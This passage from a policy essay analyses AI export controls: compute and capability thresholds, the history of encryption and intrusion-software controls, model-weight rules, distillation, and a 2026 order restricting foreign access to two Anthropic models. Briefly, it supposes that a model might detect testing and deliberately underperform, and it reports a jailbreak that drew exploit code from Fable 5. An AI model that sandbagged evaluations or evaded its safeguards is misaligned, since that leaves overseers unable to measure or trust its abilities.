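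For non-proliferation, the test applies almost unchanged. The lower bound is the computing power that a dangerous group could get unnoticed, and the upper bound is the least it would need. Suppose such a group can rent 100 H100s unnoticed for ninety days. At 40 per cent of full speed, they can perform about 3 × 10²³ operations. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations needs about 325 times as much computing power. If the requirement falls threefold a year and nothing else changes, the bounds meet in a little over five years. If it falls sixfold a year, they meet in just over three. If it falls threefold a year and the computing power the group can get also grows by 50 per cent a year, the gap narrows by a factor of 4.5 annually and the bounds meet in less than four years.

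That calculation assumes the group trains its own model. If it downloads one instead, it needs only enough chips to run it. The best open-weight models have recently trailed the leading ones by a few months. If that pattern holds for an ability that governments want to contain, a limit on training will protect them for months rather than years. To keep the longer window, a government would have to stop developers everywhere from publishing models with that ability.

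A fixed limit can therefore become stricter in one respect and looser in another. As American data centres grow, 12 million TPP becomes a smaller fraction of what the leading developers use, so a tenant held to that limit falls further behind them. But each year a tenant can also get more of any given dangerous ability from the same 12 million TPP. BIS could reasonably leave the limit unchanged if it were concerned only with China's position in the race, but it would have to keep lowering the limit to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

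### Thresholds based on dangerous abilities

Officials could set a threshold by testing models directly for dangerous abilities. For example, they might require a licence for any model that can break into a realistic test network without help, however many operations its training took. Such a threshold wouldn't weaken as training became more efficient, and it would cover a small model with an unusual ability. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a ban on publishing expert-level virology models, which would use a threshold of this kind.

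A threshold based on what a model can do would still need two bounds. The lower bound is what the best freely available model can do, and it rises with each release. If anyone can download a model that breaks into the test network, restricting another with the same ability denies an attacker little. The upper bound is the least ability that would give an attacker serious help. Testers can measure the lower bound fairly well, but to find the upper one they need to know what attackers lack, the same kind of information that the Stanford researchers couldn't get from the government.

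Timing is another difficulty. A company can estimate the number of operations in a training run before it begins, but it learns what the model can do only afterwards. By then its engineers, some of them foreign nationals, may already have worked with the model. To comply, the company also needs to know in advance how the model will be tested, and it could use that knowledge to train the model to score below the threshold.

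The hardest problem is that a model's failure in a test does little to prove that it lacks the ability. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, but when one fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, and a user who retrains it may get better results. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

If a model fails all of n independent attempts at a task, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below about 3/n, but only for that task under the test conditions. After 300 failures, the rate could still be nearly 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, an attacker who can try 200 times has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That is alarming if a failed attempt costs a few dollars of computing time, but less so if each one takes months in a laboratory.

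Tests can also be too easy. If a model completes every task, evaluators learn only the minimum it can do. This will happen more often as models approach or pass the best human experts, because people will struggle to write harder tasks or to think of everything a model might do. They can still check some results, such as whether a piece of code opens a locked computer.

When tests can't set an upper limit on a model's ability, whether the model is restricted depends on what the law presumes. Presuming that a model needs a licence, as BIS does with advanced processors at chip factories, would keep a dangerous model restricted even if a test failed to reveal the danger. It could also block a harmless model indefinitely, because developers can rarely prove that an ability is absent. The opposite presumption would leave a model unrestricted until somebody showed that it was dangerous, perhaps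 by causing harm with it.

Computing power is probably more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which to restrict. Goodman and colleagues similarly wrote in 1995 that a low limit might serve mainly to trigger a closer look at individual sales. Under this approach, an AI developer whose training run passed a set number of operations would have to submit the model for testing, and whether it needed a licence would depend on the results. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation between training operations and test scores, which supports using training operations as a first filter.

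The compute threshold for testing would still have to fall as training became more efficient. If 10²⁶ was right in January 2025, the equivalent in early 2027 would be about 10²⁵ at the threefold annual rate, and many more developers can afford that. Testers would have more models to examine each year, and tests of the most capable ones would take longer and give less certain results.

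## Can software and model weights be controlled?

A threshold determines which items need a licence, but a licence requirement has little effect if anyone can copy the item and send it abroad in minutes. Programs and model weights are both files, and whoever sends a file keeps the original. The United States has tried twice before to control software, first encryption and later hacking tools. It dropped most of the encryption controls and narrowed the controls on hacking tools until security researchers could accept them.

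### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were soldiers, diplomats and banks. The US government classed it as a munition, so the State Department licensed its export, as it did for tanks. By the early 1990s software companies wanted to build it into browsers and email for ordinary customers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, didn't want foreigners to have encryption it couldn't break.

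The two sides compromised on the length of the key. A key is a string of binary digits, so each extra digit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992 companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. 56-bit keys allow 65,536 times as many. Netscape sold Americans a browser with 128-bit keys, which allow too many combinations for any computer to search, and sold foreigners a 40-bit version.

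Like the speed limits on computers, the limit on key length became outdated. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, recovered a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days, mostly with idle workstations. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found another 40-bit key in three and a half hours, using about 250 machines. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

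The limit also didn't stop people who gave software away. In June 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that encrypted email with much longer keys. Somebody put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. By the time prosecutors closed the case without charging him, in January 1996, PGP was in use all over the world. MIT Press had meanwhile published the source code, the text that programmers write, as a book, and the government didn't restrict exports of books. In 1997 the makers of a new version exported its code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

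### The code-as-speech cases

U.S. export controls treated printed source code differently from the same code on a disk, which was hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could freely export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, then ruled that a disk holding the same code was a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, brought the best-known challenge. According to Lawfare, an online law and security publication, he had developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle and wanted to share it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. American courts rarely let the government require permission before someone speaks, so the case depended heavily on whether code counts as speech. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that it does. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a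 federal appeals court, agreed two to one that the licensing rules for encryption source code were unconstitutional. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants had no firm deadline for a final answer, and courts could not review a refusal.

The Ninth Circuit then decided to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court. The most famous appellate ruling that code is speech is therefore not binding precedent.

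Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course. In April 2000 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it didn't strike down the rules. It said the government may regulate what code does if the restriction serves a substantial interest and burdens speech no more than necessary, and it sent the case back for a judge to consider the new rules.

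### Liberalisation, 1996 to 2000

The government had begun relaxing its controls before these appeals. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. Companies could export 56-bit products for the next two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. Few customers wanted such systems. In 1998 the government dropped this requirement for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones to banks and some other businesses. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length to all but a few embargoed countries after a one-time review, and let people post source code online if they notified the government.

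The lawsuits contributed to this, as did foreign availability. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could argue that the controls cost them sales while foreign buyers got strong encryption anyway.

For most of a decade, the controls kept strong encryption out of the standard foreign versions of popular American software. The export version of Lotus Notes, an office program, used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to search for only 40. Some companies didn't want to maintain two versions, so they sold the weak one everywhere. A committee of the National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the controls had reduced the supply of strong encryption inside the United States as well. The NSA presumably read more foreign messages because of the controls,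 but how many more, and whether they mattered, is secret. The controls worked on people who used whatever came with their computer, but did little against a careful spy or criminal, who could download PGP.

Many servers kept accepting the weak ciphers after the rules ended so that old foreign browsers could still connect, and nobody removed the option after 2000. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could tamper with the opening messages of a connection could trick a modern browser and server into using an export-grade 512-bit key, which by then took about $100 of rented computing time to break. More than a third of encrypted websites accepted such keys. Two months later another team disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing keys. After about a week of preparation, the team's computers could break individual connections in a minute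 or two. Most of the people at risk in 2015 had no connection to the foreign targets of the 1990s, and many were American.

### Intrusion software

The second precedent began with European companies selling governments spyware that could break into phones and computers. Some of those governments used it against dissidents and journalists. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control "intrusion software", roughly, software that evades a device's defences to extract data or take over a program.

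The drafters saw that a control on malicious code would also apply to its victims, since a journalist might carry an infected phone across a border. They instead controlled the systems that create, deliver or direct the code, as well as the technology for developing intrusion software. The control on technology caused most of the problems.

Under a rule that BIS proposed in May 2015, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a Japanese company's router could have needed a licence to report it. To get the flaw fixed, she would have had to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation could have counted as technology for developing intrusion software, which would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS also planned a presumption of denial for tools that exploited flaws unknown to the software's maker. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of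 licences, partly because its own engineers discuss flaws across borders. Hacking contests pay researchers for flaws that manufacturers then repair, and that autumn HP withdrew from one in Tokyo because of the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the control.

BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and shelved the proposal. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. The members made minor changes that year, and in December 2017 exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack.

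BIS issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement, and the rule took effect in March 2022. It covers listed hacking systems, internet surveillance systems and related technology, but a licence exception lets most sales to most countries go ahead without a licence. The exception generally doesn't apply to government buyers in countries that concern the United States, or to private buyers in countries such as China and Russia, though researchers can still report flaws to private companies there. The exception also doesn't apply if the seller has reason to know that the buyer will break into systems without permission.

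It is hard to tell how much spyware these controls have stopped. NSO Group, perhaps the best-known seller, is based in Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member, and it sold its Pegasus spyware with the Israeli government's approval. The United States put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, which restricted the company rather than a category of code. Still, the final rule is workable, since a licensing office can deal with a few vendors who sell finished systems under contract, though not with thousands of people who trade knowledge about flaws. Model weights are more like the finished systems in that respect.

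### The control on model weights

BIS created its control on model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 as part of the Diffusion Rule. It covered the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, later training such as fine-tuning counted towards the total, while a model's architecture and supporting code were not necessarily covered. BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

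Exporting the weights of a covered model required a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume denial outside a group of close allies. The control also had its own foreign direct product rule. If a Brazilian company had trained a closed model in São Paulo on controlled American chips, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have needed an American licence to send a copy of the weights to Argentina.

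BIS exempted three kinds of model:

- Published weights were exempt, however much training they had taken.
- Closed models were exempt if their training had taken fewer operations than the training of the most advanced published model.
- Closed models built on published weights were exempt if the extra training stayed within a margin. Mondaq puts the margin at 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever is higher. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent.

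The first exemption followed from existing law, because published software and technology are not subject to the EAR. It also fitted the policy of the time, as another Commerce Department agency had advised the government in July 2024 to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. The second exemption was based on foreign availability, since a foreign buyer could download the published model instead. ArentFox Schiff note that the threshold could therefore rise. If somebody had published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would have become exempt.

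This design suits strategic denial better than non-proliferation. One danger BIS cited in the rule was that a model could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting for making chemical or biological weapons. A published model could do this just as well as a closed one, but the rule would not have restricted it, and its release might have removed the controls on other models too.

The test for the second exemption was also crude, because it compared how many operations models took to train, not how capable they were. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train but is as capable as a closed American model that took 2 × 10²⁶. The American model would still need a licence, even though a foreign buyer could download the Chinese one.

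The control was never tested in practice, because BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule just before companies had to comply. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter that welcomed the formal repeal, reports that in November 2026 BIS deleted the ECCN, its foreign direct product rule, a warning sign for exporters and the regulations' definition of "model weights".

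The repeal changed little for most companies, but it left a gap. A closed American model now has no list entry of its own, so its weights are probably EAR99 unless another entry covers them. On that reading, a company could send its best model to an ordinary firm in Shanghai without a licence, provided the firm wasn't on the Entity List and the company had no reason to expect a forbidden use, such as weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A rented rack of the chips that run the model could be more tightly controlled than the model itself. BIS could close the gap for a particular company with an "is informed" letter, and had sent one to Anthropic five months earlier. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS had also warned in May 2025 that a foreign company could be put on the Entity List for training models for firms based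 in China if those models might support forbidden uses.

### How far weights resemble encryption

People who think that controls on model weights are futile often point to the encryption program PGP. The comparison is right about publication, because no licensing office could retrieve a published model, just as a grand jury couldn't have retrieved PGP.

Encryption software and model weights are very different before publication. Encryption rests on published mathematics, so a good programmer in Finland could write a strong program without ever seeing an American one. Knowing how a frontier model works isn't enough to produce its weights. That also takes a large data centre, skilled staff and a great deal of money, and only a few companies have done it. Regulators of closed frontier weights therefore have only a few companies to watch, whereas encryption regulators in 1995 had to worry about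 every programmer with a modem.

Commercial interests differ too. Netscape wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, and the control restricted those sales. A developer of a closed model makes money by keeping the weights to itself and charging for access, so a control on deliberate exports is easy to comply with but prevents few transfers that the company would otherwise have made. A licence would matter more when a company wants to run its model in a foreign data centre, because BIS could make approval depend on how well the operator guards the copy.

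It is also uncertain whether the legal protection for source code extends to weights. The Lawfare essay that recounts Bernstein's case argues that it shouldn't, because humans read source code and use it to express ideas to one another, whereas weights are only instructions for a machine. A second Lawfare essay argues that a language model is itself a form of pure speech and that restrictions on it should face the strictest constitutional test. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wants lawyers to look for good test cases. He thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a large language model, as quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*.

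The first essay has the stronger argument about reading, since nobody learns anything from reading a list of a trillion numbers. But people do publish weights so that others can study and alter them, which resembles what Junger wanted to do with his programs. Even if weights are speech, the test in Junger's case could allow a narrow restriction backed by evidence of serious danger. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that the free-speech objection to a Californian AI safety bill is quite weak, though its authors disagree about the bill's merits.

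Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but still advises Congress to build free-speech protections into any licensing system. The objections in Bernstein's case suggest that these protections might be clear criteria, a deadline for licensing decisions and a right to go to court. Current export law provides only a weak right to go to court, because ECRA exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies.

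### Theft

Export controls do little to stop the theft of model weights, because a thief won't apply for a licence. Stealing weights is already a crime, so a control just adds a further charge if the thief is caught. Protection depends on the developer's own security against outside hackers, dishonest staff and careless partners.

Model weights are expensive to make but small enough to move easily. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send at a gigabit per second. The file is still large enough to help defenders, because a developer can strictly limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights, and the theft of a terabyte is much easier to notice than the theft of a password.

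A limited release of model weights can fail quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. Meta had been relaxed about sharing the model, so the case is weak evidence of how well a company would protect its most valuable one, but it does show that it is hard to police many trusted recipients.

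The harm from a theft depends on the purpose of the control. A rival that steals today's best model catches up at once, but its advantage fades as the developer trains better ones. The rival may also learn something about how to train its own models. A terrorist who steals a model that can help develop a pathogen can keep using it for as long as they have a copy.

### Distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models by training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. The dispute is about companies distilling a competitor's model without permission. The weights never leave the competitor's computers, so a control on weights such as ECCN 4E091 would not have applied, even if BIS had enforced it.

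In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to extract abilities from its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

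The numbers come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also campaigns for tighter chip controls. They count the questions asked but don't measure how much the resulting models improved. DeepSeek, whose success did most to start the argument, accounts for about 1 per cent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's total. If each answer averaged a thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), all the exchanges together would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion that a developer might use to train a large model from scratch. A small set of very good answers can still be valuable late in training, when a model is learning to reason or write code. Distillation probably narrows the gap for developers who already have a capable model and the chips to train it, but it is unlikely to give anyone else a frontier model.

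Distillation is awkward to block because the use of any one account can look ordinary. Anthropic's figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a few weeks. A developer has to look for patterns across accounts, and it loses real customers if it cuts off too many. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, argues that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. That seems right for distillation, because only the provider sees the traffic. Whether the government can require a licence for the access itself is a separate legal question.

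### Chinese open-weight models

The firmest limit on American controls is that Chinese developers publish strong models of their own, such as Moonshot's Kimi series. BIS can't refuse a licence for a file that a company in Beijing has already put on the internet. Even the Diffusion Rule, which covered foreign models trained on American chips, didn't apply to published weights.

Some administration officials suggested in 2026 that they would restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press. Technology companies campaigned against this. Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers, like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. A restriction on Americans using Chinese models would work more like an import ban than an export control. It might hurt Moonshot's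 business, but it wouldn't stop anyone abroad from getting the model.

The US could also try to stop American developers from publishing model weights. BIS could do this by removing the exclusion for published information, as it did for encryption source code in 1996, but it would probably face the same kind of lawsuit that rule did. A Just Security article argues that such a control would end open access without addressing misuse at home, and would do little about foreign risks. Another predicts that universities, start-ups and governments around the world would build on Chinese models instead, because most can't afford to train their own.

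These objections are strong when a comparable Chinese model is already available. They are weaker when a model has a dangerous ability that no published model has. If its developer delays publication, the ability stays out of reach of everyone who can't train such a model, and a licence requirement could force the delay. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. No chokepoint remains once a model is published. The delay would last only until another developer published a model with the same ability. Chinese open models are only months behind, so it would be short unless Beijing also had reasons to hold such models back.

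## Is access to a hosted model an export? The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A control on weights doesn't affect most users of a frontier model, who only send requests to the developer's computers and get answers back. For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated that exchange as an export and required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

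### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes from a copy of the letter. Until further notice, the company needed an individual licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to release it to a foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

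The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, apart from permanent residents. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited promises from Anthropic to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on releasing future models. Lutnick reserved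 the right to reimpose the requirement.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June. The American company, which has employees in Canada, argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers. It dropped its claims after the withdrawal, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July, so no judge ruled on the order.

### Why Commerce acted

The reason for the order is disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. The researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one.

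David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called it a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor flaws. The company says it later tested weaker models and that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. It also says every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, foreigners could still use other models to get everything the Amazon researchers had found with Fable 5. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while it was trying to get its product back on sale.

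On the night of the order, an administration official gave Axios a somewhat different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). By that account, the release depended on the security of those systems as well as on any repair to Fable 5.

Hoefer mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with the company. If true, the report would fit one of the order's legal grounds better than the jailbreak does.

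Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, did little to settle this when he testified to a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. He said the order reflected the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments. Anthropic says the centre's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

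### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A model that can find unknown software flaws is plausibly such a technology. But the same section requires an interagency process and public notice when officials identify an emerging technology. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process. Kessler later testified that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters don't require one. That may be true of such letters in general, but it doesn't explain why Commerce could skip the procedure required by the section Lutnick cited.

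Mayer Brown also objects that information counts as technology under ECRA only if it is necessary for some item, and that Lutnick didn't identify one.

He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence service, or be used for military intelligence, in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give this finding some factual basis. But the order's breadth is a problem, because it also applied to people such as a nurse in Denmark.

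The government could answer that an online service can't tell the nurse from an intelligence officer using a false name. Loveless sets out this side of the case in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, which is that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and argue about the technical details later. That is a reasonable response to an emergency, but as a reading of section 744.22 it would turn a rule about a few countries' intelligence services into a power over any online product those services might misuse.

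Both grounds also assume that letting somebody use a model counts as exporting or releasing it. BIS had taken the opposite view of cloud services for seventeen years.

### Three opinions on the cloud

In reply to a company's question, BIS said in January 2009 that the EAR didn't cover computing capacity rented over the internet, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. The provider wasn't the exporter of whatever the customer produced, and TIMEWELL quotes BIS as adding that the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality.

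A second opinion, in January 2011, covered foreign administrators who might see customers' controlled data while running a provider's systems. BIS reasoned that the provider wasn't exporting the data, so it wasn't making a deemed export to its staff either. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) notes that the two opinions put the burden of compliance on the customer.

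The 2014 opinion comes closest to the case of a hosted model. It concerned customers who used software entirely in the cloud, without downloading it, and BIS applied its 2009 reasoning. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* concluded that remote use doesn't export the software, but warned that serving a user in Iran this way would still break Treasury sanctions, which cover services.

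These opinions are advice on particular facts, and BIS may change its reading. But cloud companies have relied on them for years, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House apparently thought BIS still lacked authority over remote access when it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026.

The services BIS had in mind, such as servers rented in 2009, provided computing power to customers who brought their own expertise. A frontier model can also provide expertise to customers who have none, such as someone asking how to break into a network.

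### Capability or output

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the weights of hosted models stay in the United States while access to their capability crosses the border. The argument for treating access as an export starts from this point. Suppose a foreign intelligence officer wants a way into a power company's network. If he stole the weights, he would need chips and engineers to run the model. If he has an account, the developer supplies both. Either way, he learns of the same flaw in the network and gets the same code to exploit it, so a control that covers only the weights misses the transfer of capability.

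Access may also give away part of the model through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to make this argument but doubts that it would succeed. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The regulations also treat source code and object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, differently. Giving a foreigner source code inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work. It is hard to see, then, why a conversation with a model should count as a release just because distillation is possible.

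A better argument is that the user does receive the model's answers, and Rozenshtein suggests that some of these could be controlled technology in their own right. For example, an explanation of how to exploit an unpublished flaw might count as technology for developing intrusion software, which is on the control list. Sending it abroad would then be an export even if using the model was not. On this theory, though, nobody would need a licence to send the same user help with a tax form. Lutnick's order restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular outputs.

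The effect of a rule on outputs would depend on how well the developer's filters work. If Fable 5 reliably refused to write exploits, almost none of its output sent abroad would need a licence. If anyone could get around the filters, Commerce would have a reason to stop all foreign use until Anthropic fixed them. The disagreement over the jailbreak therefore matters legally as well as politically.

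### Four kinds of user

If a Canadian researcher at Anthropic opens the file of weights, that is probably a release of technology, and therefore a deemed export to Canada. Whether she needs a licence depends on how the weights are classified. BIS deleted their list entry in November 2026, so she probably doesn't need one unless Commerce sends another letter. A Canadian in the sales department who only chats with the model is much more like a customer. The June order covered both. Rozenshtein warned that restricting foreign staff could shut out the researchers needed to fix the safeguards, and Lutnick exempted them in his second letter.

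An ordinary customer may give the company an email address, a payment card and an internet address, which shows roughly where he is but not which passport he holds. A German student in Ohio is a foreign person. An American on holiday in Lyon isn't, but the order also covered exports to any destination, so his session would be an export to France if access counts as export. The company would therefore have to know where each user is and whether he is a foreign person. If it had 50 million foreign users and its check wrongly let through 1 per cent of them, half a million people would be using the model without a licence. Checking everyone's passport would reduce the errors, but it would take far longer than 90 minutes and wouldn't stop people from lending out their accounts.

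Software agents, programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, make this harder. Suppose a Munich company runs an agent on a server in Virginia, and the agent calls Fable 5 ten thousand times a night through an American reseller. Every request comes from an American address and an American customer. The agent has no nationality, so officials would have to look for the person behind it, and the Munich company is a foreign person because it is incorporated abroad. If access is an export, Anthropic has made ten thousand exports a night without knowing the company was using its model. If only outputs count, the Munich company may be the exporter when its agent sends the results to Germany. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based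 on users' nationality.

Suppose a Shanghai manufacturer asks a hosted model to design a turbine blade, and after a week the model delivers drawings and a production process. It hardly matters here whether access is an export, because sending the drawings to Shanghai is an export if they contain listed technology, just as it would be if American engineers had made them. But American engineers would know what they were designing, while the developer's staff may not have read the drawings. The developer would therefore need software that can recognise controlled technology before the drawings are sent. If the model instead produced a better delivery schedule, the result might help an army considerably without being on any list.

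Another BIS rule, Section 744.6, restricts Americans from knowingly supporting certain foreign military-intelligence services, even if they export nothing. Commerce can therefore stop a company from serving a customer the company knows to be one of those services, without calling access an export. But it can't use the rule to restrict customers whom nobody has identified, and the June order was mostly about them.

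### A fast order with no published standard

BIS needs months or years to write a regulation, but Lutnick's letter took a product away from what Anthropic called "hundreds of millions of people" in one evening. That speed would have been valuable if the jailbreak had been as dangerous as Sacks said. But the order also took Fable 5 away from people who use it to find and repair flaws, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected, according to Baran.

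"Is informed" letters are fairly routine, and Nvidia has received them about its exports to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the letter as ordinary but its breadth as unprecedented. A chip company told to stop selling to one Chinese buyer can usually guess why and keep its other customers. Anthropic lost every customer for the two models, and there was no published standard it could follow to get them back.

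Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. The four House members asked for much the same thing, asking what evidence Commerce had, whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to rescind the order.

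Without a published standard, it was also hard for outsiders to rule out a grudge as the motive for the order. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. A federal judge later found the Pentagon's designation to be unlawful retaliation, but that ruling concerned a different department and does not establish Lutnick's motives.

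Legion might still have lost, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Commerce can therefore send a similar letter at any time, and the company that receives it will have no earlier ruling against such letters to cite.

### Voluntary review under the June executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had set out a gentler approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order is mostly about protecting computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. For example, it directed officials to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

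Section 3 gave agencies 60 days, until around August 1, to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

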